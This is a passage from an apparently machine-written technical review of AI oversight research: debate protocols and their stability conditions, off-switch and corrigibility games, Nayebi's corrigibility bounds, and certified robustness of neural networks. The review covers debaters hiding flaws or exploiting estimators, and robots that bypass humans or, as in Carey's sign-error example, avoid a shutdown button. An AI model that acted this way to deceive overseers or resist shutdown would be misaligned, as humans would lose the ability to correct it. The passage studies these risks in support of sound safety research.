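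The number of judgements then grows like K². For an argument whose T steps must all hold, K can be as large as T, and the protocol reduces the number of judgements only if K is well below √T. The constants are also large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem.

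### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to recursive debate, in which nobody writes out the whole argument. It gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator states how likely each claim is to be true. With p as the estimator's probability for the current claim, a round goes as follows:

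1. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims with an agreed rule for combining them.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, given the answers to the earlier ones.
3. A random draw from these probabilities gives every subclaim an answer, and the rule turns the answers into a result M, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if not.
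4. The prover receives rᵏ · a · (M − p), where a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim.

Here k counts down to 0 and r is less than 1, so later rounds carry larger rewards. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and this judgement replaces M. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, r^(d+1) for a debate of d rounds, if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer.

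An estimator that lies about the main claim must later either contradict the lie or disagree with the human judge. An honest prover gains when that happens, and because the rewards rise during the debate, this gain outweighs its earlier losses. Suppose instead that the prover lies and hides one false subclaim among 100. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.99 without knowing which is false. Unless the prover knows more than the estimator, it can't predict the direction of any error, so its expected gain is zero. The paper proves that a suitable estimator exists for every prover. The estimator only has to give probabilities that this prover cannot distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions, so it does not need to find the flaw.

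The main theorem compares what honesty and dishonesty can earn. Let ρ measure the argument's sensitivity, as defined below, and let R = 1/ρ^(d+1). Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, each on all but a fraction ε of questions. Honesty then earns at least (1 − 2ε)R. If the prover answers a fraction g of questions wrongly, the estimator can hold its average payoff to (1 − g)R + η, where a smaller η requires more computation. If training leaves the prover within α of its best payoff, against an estimator that always replies almost as well as possible, then

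g ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)/R,

which is below 5ε if η and α are each at most εR, with α strictly smaller.

That last condition sets a very small tolerance for imperfect training. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 0.01, R is 1/4,096 and α must be below about 2.4 millionths, while the reward in the final round alone can be as high as 1. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 4^q/η², which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for ten subclaims per round. A real estimator may need much less computation, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

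### The stability condition

In the 2025 version, an argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every conditional probability by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The value of ρ must be below 1, and the main theorem uses ½, so errors have to shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the conclusion.

This condition does not cover errors that occur together. Suppose five subclaims are all true and the majority decides the conclusion. An estimator could assign probability 0.99 to all five being true and 0.01 to all five being false. Its error is then 0.01 on each subclaim and also 0.01 on the conclusion, so taking the majority has not reduced the error. The condition does not apply because, in the rare case where the first subclaim comes out false, the estimator's probabilities for the other four are completely wrong.

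A July 2026 revision corrects the definition. An argument is now ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has an overall probability of at most ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The smallest such ρ is the argument's fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers, a quantity from the theory of how many inputs an algorithm must read. This smallest ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. If the conclusion requires a minimum number of subclaims to hold, the smallest ρ is the number that hold divided by the number that would have to fail to overturn the conclusion.

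| Argument | Failures that overturn it | ρ | Largest effect of errors of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all needed | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, majority needed | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree, majority needed | 17 | 3.9 | 0.004 |
| 99 of 99 papers agree, majority needed | 50 | 2.0 | 0.002 |

Like a condition number, ρ is the largest factor by which errors in the inputs can grow in the answer, and over d rounds the factor can reach ρᵈ. But ρ is specific to an argument, and another argument for the same claim may have a smaller ρ. An ill-conditioned system of equations can give a wrong answer without warning, whereas an unstable argument mainly means that an honest prover loses its reward. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If no stable argument exists, the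 prover's average payoff should fall below a known threshold, so developers can see that training has not succeeded, provided they have trained the estimator well.

### Which claims have stable arguments

Claims that rest on many separate studies, witnesses or measurements are good candidates for stable arguments, as the table's third and fourth rows suggest. Mathematical proofs, security claims and plans with many necessary steps usually aren't, because one mistake can defeat the whole argument. Some questions are harder to classify, and Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, offers the example of whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. The argument would depend on what makes a proof natural, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

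A debater might try to stabilise a fragile argument by supporting each step with several pieces of evidence. The 2025 version proves that this works under its original definition if enough independent evidence exists. Suppose each of 100 steps has 11 independent pieces of evidence, each right 90 per cent of the time. A majority vote is then wrong about a given step with probability 0.0003, and about any of the 100 steps with probability at most 3 per cent. But if a shared cause makes all the evidence for a step wrong 1 per cent of the time, the argument fails more than 60 per cent of the time. According to the paper, asking the judge more questions cannot verify independence, which requires knowing how the evidence arose.

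Under the corrected definition, the same redundancy doesn't help. Six wrong items out of 1,100 can still overturn the conclusion, so ρ for the whole argument rises from 100 to about 183. Splitting the 100 steps into ten groups of ten gives a ρ of 10 in each of two rounds, but the product is still 100. The argument would benefit from independence only if the rules stopped the estimator from assuming that errors occur together, and the judge would need good grounds for that restriction.

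### Checking stability during the debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which the opponent checks stability in every round. The prover splits the claim and states which subclaims are true. The opponent then solves a linear program to compute ρ from those answers and the combining rule. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. The calculation doesn't require knowing which subclaims are actually true. But it may have to consider up to 2^q combinations of errors, and it assumes that the combining rule is right, for example that most published papers on a topic can be trusted.

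The opponent can use the same calculation to decide how often to pick each subclaim for the next round. If 66 of 99 papers are said to support a claim that is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so picking one of the 66 at random finds an error about one time in four. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, whereas the full tree has 99⁵, or about ten billion, endpoints. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

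Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only use of human judgement is to ask questions with separate answers. A checker must ask about at least 80 steps of a 100-step argument to be right 90 per cent of the time, if the argument needs every step. Any protocol of this kind must therefore ask many questions to check a fragile argument.

Their guarantee still assumes an error-free judge. To catch a lie with 95 per cent probability in the five-round example, one would run about 3,100 debates and reject the claim if the prover lost any. But if the judge is wrong once in 1,000 judgements, an honest prover would also lose at least one debate about 95 per cent of the time. Comparing the prover's loss rate with the judge's error rate would help only if someone knew the error rate very precisely for the questions the prover chose. In the worst case, the judge errs exactly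 where the flaw is, so the protocol can tolerate an error rate of about 1/ρᵈ, the reciprocal of the amplification factor.

Stability may make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They prove that a verifier can check a single untrusted prover if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. In one version, the number of questions put to people grows in proportion to the reciprocal of that fraction. They think it natural to require this stability of any calculation based on human judgement, since people make mistakes. The 66-of-99 argument meets the requirement because any 16 answers can be wrong without changing its result, but a single wrong answer is enough to break the 100-step argument.

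### Objections and experiments

Barnes praised the 2025 work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the original post and that its stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. She had always thought the difficulty was recognising good arguments that look obfuscated, not rejecting bad ones. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Barnes also acknowledged that debaters in her own experiments might have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

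One commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory needs the two to have similar knowledge and ability, and would fail against a stronger or very different prover. Another commenter asked about consistent human biases. Irving called this a big issue, because a bias can make the full argument unsafe before debate shortens it. Stability limits the effect of small errors in probabilities, but it can't correct a judge who is consistently and confidently wrong about the same kind of claim.

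In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to debate questions about long passages. Both began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and larger models judged the final subclaims. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information, and truthful reasoning did not emerge. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and what models learn through gradient-based training, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure.

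That diagnosis fits the theorem's tiny training tolerance, but their experiment tests the theorem only loosely. They trained the estimator to be accurate, whereas the theorem assumes that it plays its best reply to the prover. They took majority votes on the final subclaims to reflect the stability condition, which makes those judgements steadier but doesn't limit ρ. A model this small also sometimes failed to give a valid probability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more generally that theories of oversight should centre on learning, because training may not produce an answer even if a judge could certify it.

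Experiments with simpler forms of debate have gone better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records judges' opinions before the debate, which separates its effect from what the judges already knew. The difference it reports between humans and weaker models matters for training, because developers may want to use such models as judges to save human effort.

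These results measure accuracy on questions that researchers chose, but not how well debate resists a debater who is trying to hide a flaw. Irving wrote in 2025 that the follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes called for trained, well-informed judges and for testing whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, rather than just whether it beats a baseline.

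## Corrigibility results when beliefs or training are slightly wrong

Preference inference, reward models and debate all try to give an AI system the right goal or the right answer. Corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down, is a fallback for when they fail. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", although rational agents have reasons to resist. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not prevent or cause the button press, builds only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

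Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, because the agent achieves less of the goal once it is off. Soares and colleagues tried to add corrigibility to a given goal, but at best they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that aims only to benefit the human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only beliefs about it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the human decide whether to allow the action.

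A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the human's decision then carries useful information.

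If the robot is certain of U, however, it has no reason to wait for a human who might get the decision wrong. For normally distributed beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess).

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer to the human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

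### How much human error deference survives

A two-outcome version of the game, which is not in the paper, turns this into a single tolerance. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p, which is at least ½, and −1 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e, and acting is worth 2p − 1. The robot defers only while

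e < 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As the robot learns more about what the human wants, p rises and the tolerance shrinks towards zero. In Doyle's LQG design, too, better performance on the nominal model left less margin.

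A robot with correct beliefs stops deferring to the human only when deferring would do harm, but one with wrong beliefs may stop when deferring would help. Suppose an action is worth 1 if good and −1 if bad, the probability p that it is good is 0.6, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time when deciding whether to allow it. Waiting for the human is then worth 0.5 on average, and acting immediately is worth 0.2. A robot that wrongly puts p at 0.95 expects 0.9 from acting and 0.85 from waiting, so it bypasses the human to gain 0.05 and loses 0.3 on average. With this human, the robot defers only if its estimate of p is below 0.9.

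A designer could build in extra doubt, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces the robot's value, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In the two-outcome game with p at 0.99, a robot that always waits for this human earns 0.89 on average, while one that acts without waiting earns 0.98.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The proof implies that waiting is better than acting when the harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions exceeds the benefit lost by stopping good ones.

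The two kinds of human error therefore have very different effects. At p = 0.95, the agent still defers to a careless overseer who allows every good action and catches only one bad action in ten, since waiting is worth 0.905 and acting 0.9. It does not defer to a cautious overseer who catches every bad action but also stops 6 per cent of the good ones, because waiting is then worth 0.893.

Higher stakes change how deference fails. If the bad outcome has a value of −100 instead of −1, acting at p = 0.95 has an expected value of about −4, so the robot's best alternative to waiting for the human is to switch itself off. It does so once the human's error rate in each direction exceeds 16 per cent, which is much safer than acting without waiting.

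### A wrong reward function and private information

The off-switch game is part of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a human and an AI system share the human's reward function but only the human knows it fully. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programming error prevents the system from learning the true reward function.

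In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 in one case and −50 in another, equally likely, case. A safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which case holds and advises the system. With probability 10 per cent, the system's code contains a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human advises. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than the maximum gain of 2. Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it. The game is worth playing only if the chance of a sign error is below about 6 per cent.

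Carey then tries several repairs:

- Hard-coding the system to obey the button raises the game's value to 0.9, but if the system can avoid the situation in which the button works, it does.
- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system shut down every time, so it achieves nothing.
- Compensating the system for whatever it would have earned works if avoiding the button costs it slightly, and fails if avoiding the button gains it slightly, for instance because it can reuse the button's parts.

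The last repair fails if the system gains even slightly from avoiding the button. The earlier theorems do not cover these cases because they assume that the system's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it even when its reward function, beliefs or list of actions are wrong. A guarantee for such a system would still need assumptions, but far fewer.

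Deference can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI system knows. In their example, the system has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the system knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which one the computer runs. Running the code is worth:

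| Computer | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new version, which gives an average of 1. If the system runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is 7/4. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. Letting the system tell the human everything it has observed restores full deference. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a partial remedy, giving the human more information, makes the system defer less.

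### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference for its own sake instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent's utility has five separate terms:

1. Deference is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the off-switch remains as likely to work as before, and negative if that probability changes.
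3. Truthfulness is +1 if all the agent's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is a penalty between 0 and −1 for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task reward lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these terms, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain lower down can justify a failure higher up. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting gains 2 on deference. At worst it loses 2 on truthfulness, 1 on caution and 2B on the task. The net gain is therefore at least

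Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

The same reasoning gives the margins Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for replacing a lie with the truth and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ for avoiding a caution penalty, where c is the smallest non-zero penalty. If all three margins are positive, every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and incurs no caution penalty, and it maximises task reward subject to those constraints.

This exact single-round theorem holds however irrational the human is and whatever each side knows, so it does not need the assumptions that caused problems in the off-switch game. The drawback is that the agent would also defer to the toddler. Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone does not ensure a good outcome, and adds the assumption that the human stops any action with a lower expected value than shutting down.

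### The error bound and what it needs

Nayebi's next theorem allows for two kinds of error. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned utility and the intended one over all possible histories of the game. The planning error ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable utility. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs a caution penalty is then at most

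(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

For example, if the weights are 100, 75, 50, 40 and 1, with B = 1 and c = 0.1, the margins are 58, 58 and 2, and the second bracket is about 0.53. If each of the five terms can be wrong by η, the weighted errors can add up to 266η. With perfect planning, the failure probability is at most about 570η.

| Largest error in any term | Bound on the probability of failure |
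|---|---|
| 0.01 | none |
| 0.001 | 57% |
| 0.0001 | 5.7% |
| 0.00001 | 0.57% |

The factor of 570 serves as a condition number. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves it unchanged, because the errors grow along with the margins. Most of the factor comes from the caution term, whose smallest penalty is only 0.1, and reducing the task's weight almost to zero would still leave a factor of 300. Planning also has to be accurate, because a shortfall of 0.02 from a best possible total of about 150 adds 1 percentage point to the bound.

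The factor of 4 is larger than it needs to be. Nayebi measures planning error against the intended utility, and a policy that is nearly optimal by that measure rarely fails, whatever the model error. Developers can measure only how well the policy maximises the learned utility. If ε_ctrl instead means how far the policy falls short of the optimum for the learned utility, the same argument gives ε_ctrl + 2ε_model, which halves the figures in the table.

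A larger problem is that developers cannot measure ε_model by testing. Nayebi summarises the result in terms of mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every history. If the learned truthfulness term scores a lie as true in one of every million histories, its mean-squared error is 0.000004, and a test on 100,000 histories has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. But the term is wrong by 2 in that history and has a weight of 50, so ε_model is 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. Training may also make that lie common, as optimising a reward model can make its rare errors common.

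The proof relies on a weaker assumption than the theorem states, because it uses only the average error over the histories that the trained policy produces and those it would produce with one kind of failure removed. Developers could sample such histories and check them. For lies scored as true, keeping the bound below 1 per cent would require an error rate under about one in 11,000, and confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 32,000 checked histories without an error. But anyone who can check those histories can also count the policy's failures directly, and 300 histories without a failure are enough to support the same 1 per cent claim. The theorem adds something to this direct test only if the limit on model error also holds in situations that nobody has tested.

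Nayebi suggests ways to build each term for current language models, such as fact-checking against retrieved documents for truthfulness, and describes the remaining work as ordinary machine-learning work on data coverage and generalisation. This understates the difficulty, because a truthfulness checker that is right 99 per cent of the time would be useful in practice but would still have a largest error of 2.

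### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the theorem to T rounds with a discount rate γ, and requires the agent to pass the same five terms on to any agents it creates. Waiting in one round might now change what happens in all later ones. To rule out a net loss, the proof requires every margin to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

Nayebi considers the three margins one at a time and concludes that suitable weights exist for γ below ⅓ when c = 1. But raising any weight also raises this threshold. For all three conditions and the ordering of the weights to hold together, γ must be below 1/11, so the agent must value the next round at less than a tenth of the present one.

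For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping, which limits the size of the rewards. If the limit is K in every round, waiting can gain at most 2K now but could lose up to 2Kγ/(1 − γ) later. Once γ reaches ½, the possible loss is at least as large as the possible gain, so this kind of clipping cannot help. It would help to assume that waiting now never makes the agent do worse on the four safety terms later. Waiting could then reduce only task reward in later rounds, so large enough weight gaps would work for any γ below 1.

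Even so, the bound would remain weak over long periods. It is proportional to the errors, with a factor of 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.99, this factor is 171 for 100 rounds and 2.3 million for 1,000, and the model error is multiplied by a further 100. The factor grows because of discounting. A late failure reduces the agent's discounted reward very little, so even a nearly optimal policy may fail often near the end.

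Two further parts of the theorem guarantee less than they appear to. The first concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the listed failures, the probability that the meter ever passes 0.9 in 100 rounds is at most 99.6 per cent. The second guarantees that people end up no worse off than if they had shut the agent down at once. Its error tolerance is zero, because a positive tolerance would require the worst safe history to earn more than the maximum task reward, which is impossible. The single-round version has a positive tolerance if the agent's average task reward is positive when it does not fail.

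### Agreement within ε, with probability 1 − δ

A separate paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems try to agree on the value of several objectives. Each agent starts with its own beliefs and revises them as messages arrive. The agents succeed if, for each objective, every pair of agents ends up with expected values within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

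Writing ε and δ into the definition makes it possible to calculate the price of more precision. For one objective and two agents, Nayebi's earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), shows that the number of messages needed is at most proportional to

D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task. Tightening both ε and δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the second term from 10,000 to 100 million. The first term can be much larger, since a task that involves 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states.

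These two numbers measure how far the conclusion may fall short, unlike a stability margin, which measures how far an assumption may be wrong. The framework also relaxes some assumptions. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem and Scott Aaronson's 2005 approximate version both require everyone to start from the same prior beliefs. Nayebi drops that requirement and proves, using Ziv Hellman's 2013 measure of the distance between priors, that agents can reach agreement however far apart their priors are. The agents must still update their beliefs rationally and know what information the others started with, and the theorem includes no tolerance for errors in either condition. The agents may also agree on a wrong estimate, because the person's own estimate may be wrong.

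For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi allows noisy messages, but the noise must follow a triangular distribution whose width is at most a twentieth of ε. Uniform noise is not enough for the proof, so the shape of the noise distribution matters as well as its size. The time bound for these agents grows exponentially with D.

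## Certified bounds for neural networks and safety filters

Nayebi's error bounds depend on a limit on how wrong a learned function can be in every case, which testing cannot supply. Researchers can use a trained network's weights to calculate a worst-case limit for a narrower question, which is how far an input can move before the network changes its answer. This question became pressing in 2013 and 2014, when two groups independently found that changes too small to see could make image classifiers give a different answer. Many of the defences that followed worked against known attacks but failed against better ones. A certificate proves that no change within a stated distance alters the answer, so it also covers attacks within that distance that nobody has invented yet.

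### From a margin to a radius

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. L limits how much the function can amplify a change in its input, as the H-infinity norm limits how much a system can amplify a signal.

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. Its margin is the gap between the top score and the next. If the input moves a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. The gap closes fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, Lr/√2 each, which narrows it by √2 · Lr. The answer therefore cannot change while

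r < margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant L of 10, the certified radius is 0.14. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once L is known, computing the certificate takes no more computation than running the network once.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.14 is about 36/255, a standard benchmark. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers. Within this radius, one number can change by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all of them can change by about two-thirds of a step each.

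### Finding the constant

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. The product can be far too large. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x|, which has a constant of 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of its two weight matrices has a largest singular value of √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius is half what it could be.

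In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced a tighter method, LipSDP. It borrows from robust control the idea of replacing an awkward component with a quadratic inequality that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. If the input to a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b in the same direction and by no more than a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0. In the example, let x change by d and the outputs of the two units by p and q. Then p(d − p) and q(−d − q) are both at least zero, and

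d² − (p + q)² = (d − p + q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(−d − q).

No term on the right can be negative, so the network's output, which changes by p + q, never changes by more than d. This proves that the constant is 1. LipSDP searches for the multipliers (here both are 2) that prove the smallest constant. The search is convex but takes a lot of computation for large networks. The resulting bound can also be conservative, because each inequality covers only one unit. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, these inequalities prove only a constant of 2.

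Even an exact Lipschitz constant would not help most ordinary networks, because their outputs are sensitive to small input changes. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard image classifier around one photograph. It falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certified radius there could be larger. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same photograph. Designers usually build such networks by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal, which makes all its singular values equal to 1, and then train them to produce large margins.

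### Certifying by adding noise

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's weights. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under the noise, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the answer cannot change within a radius of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

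where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

The formula covers the worst classifier with those probabilities, which has a flat boundary between the two classes. If the boundary is 1.16 away, or 2.33 standard deviations, the noise carries the input across it 1 per cent of the time. Moving the input straight towards the boundary changes the vote fastest, and the vote is tied when the input reaches it.

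In practice the user has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the user can conclude only that p_A exceeds 99.3 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. That limits the radius to 1.23 when σ = 0.5, and 100,000 copies raise the limit only to 1.91. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that smoothing typically takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original network.

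### Accuracy and cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu and colleagues' networks, all with a constant of 1, outperform earlier networks of this kind on most measures. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Radius | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
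|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 256 million | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet rows describe two networks, each trained for its own radius. Training took about 18 minutes per pass through the data on a machine with eight H100 chips.

Larger networks have brought modest gains in certified accuracy. Doubling the ImageNet network from one to two billion parameters raised it by about one percentage point. An earlier network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7 per cent at the smaller radius, with the help of generated training images. Such images also helped on CIFAR-10, where a network with 512 million parameters certified 81.7 per cent at 36/255. But Brau and colleagues cite measurements in which certified accuracy rose by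 only about 5 per cent each time the training set doubled.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a finished network's output has a required property for every input in a given set, or to find a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so some cases take too long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition with 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

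This success rate depends on the choice of problems. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. One benchmark uses image classifiers based on transformers, the architecture behind language models. However, its two networks have only about 70,000 parameters each and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly.

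Kaulen, who helped to organise the competition, also ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be certifiable. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases within 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to more than 800 hours of computing without an answer. For CIFAR-10, with every pixel value free to move by 2/255, the results for two of the networks were:

| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
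|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network looks less robust, but its true figure could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, and the other network's could be anywhere from 66.0 to 72.6 per cent. The verifier's time limit leaves these ranges too wide to tell which network is more robust.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate proves that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, but not that the output is right. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy does count correct answers, but only on test images that people have already labelled.

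A certificate also does not guarantee that real changes will be small in the chosen measure. Brightening a small photograph by 5 of the 255 brightness levels is hard to notice, but it moves the image by a distance of 1.09, nearly eight times the benchmark radius of 36/255. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a more natural measure, how far a camera moves in a room, but its problems cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

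The program that issues the certificate can also be wrong. A common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small. If the program computes 8 when the true constant is 10, it certifies a radius of 0.18 instead of 0.14. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.4 per cent of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on far more than the remaining 1.6 per cent.

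In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. The organisers also had to change their tolerance rules. To allow for rounding, they had accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints slightly. But this enlarged the perturbation set, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now the input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by up to 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

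### Language models

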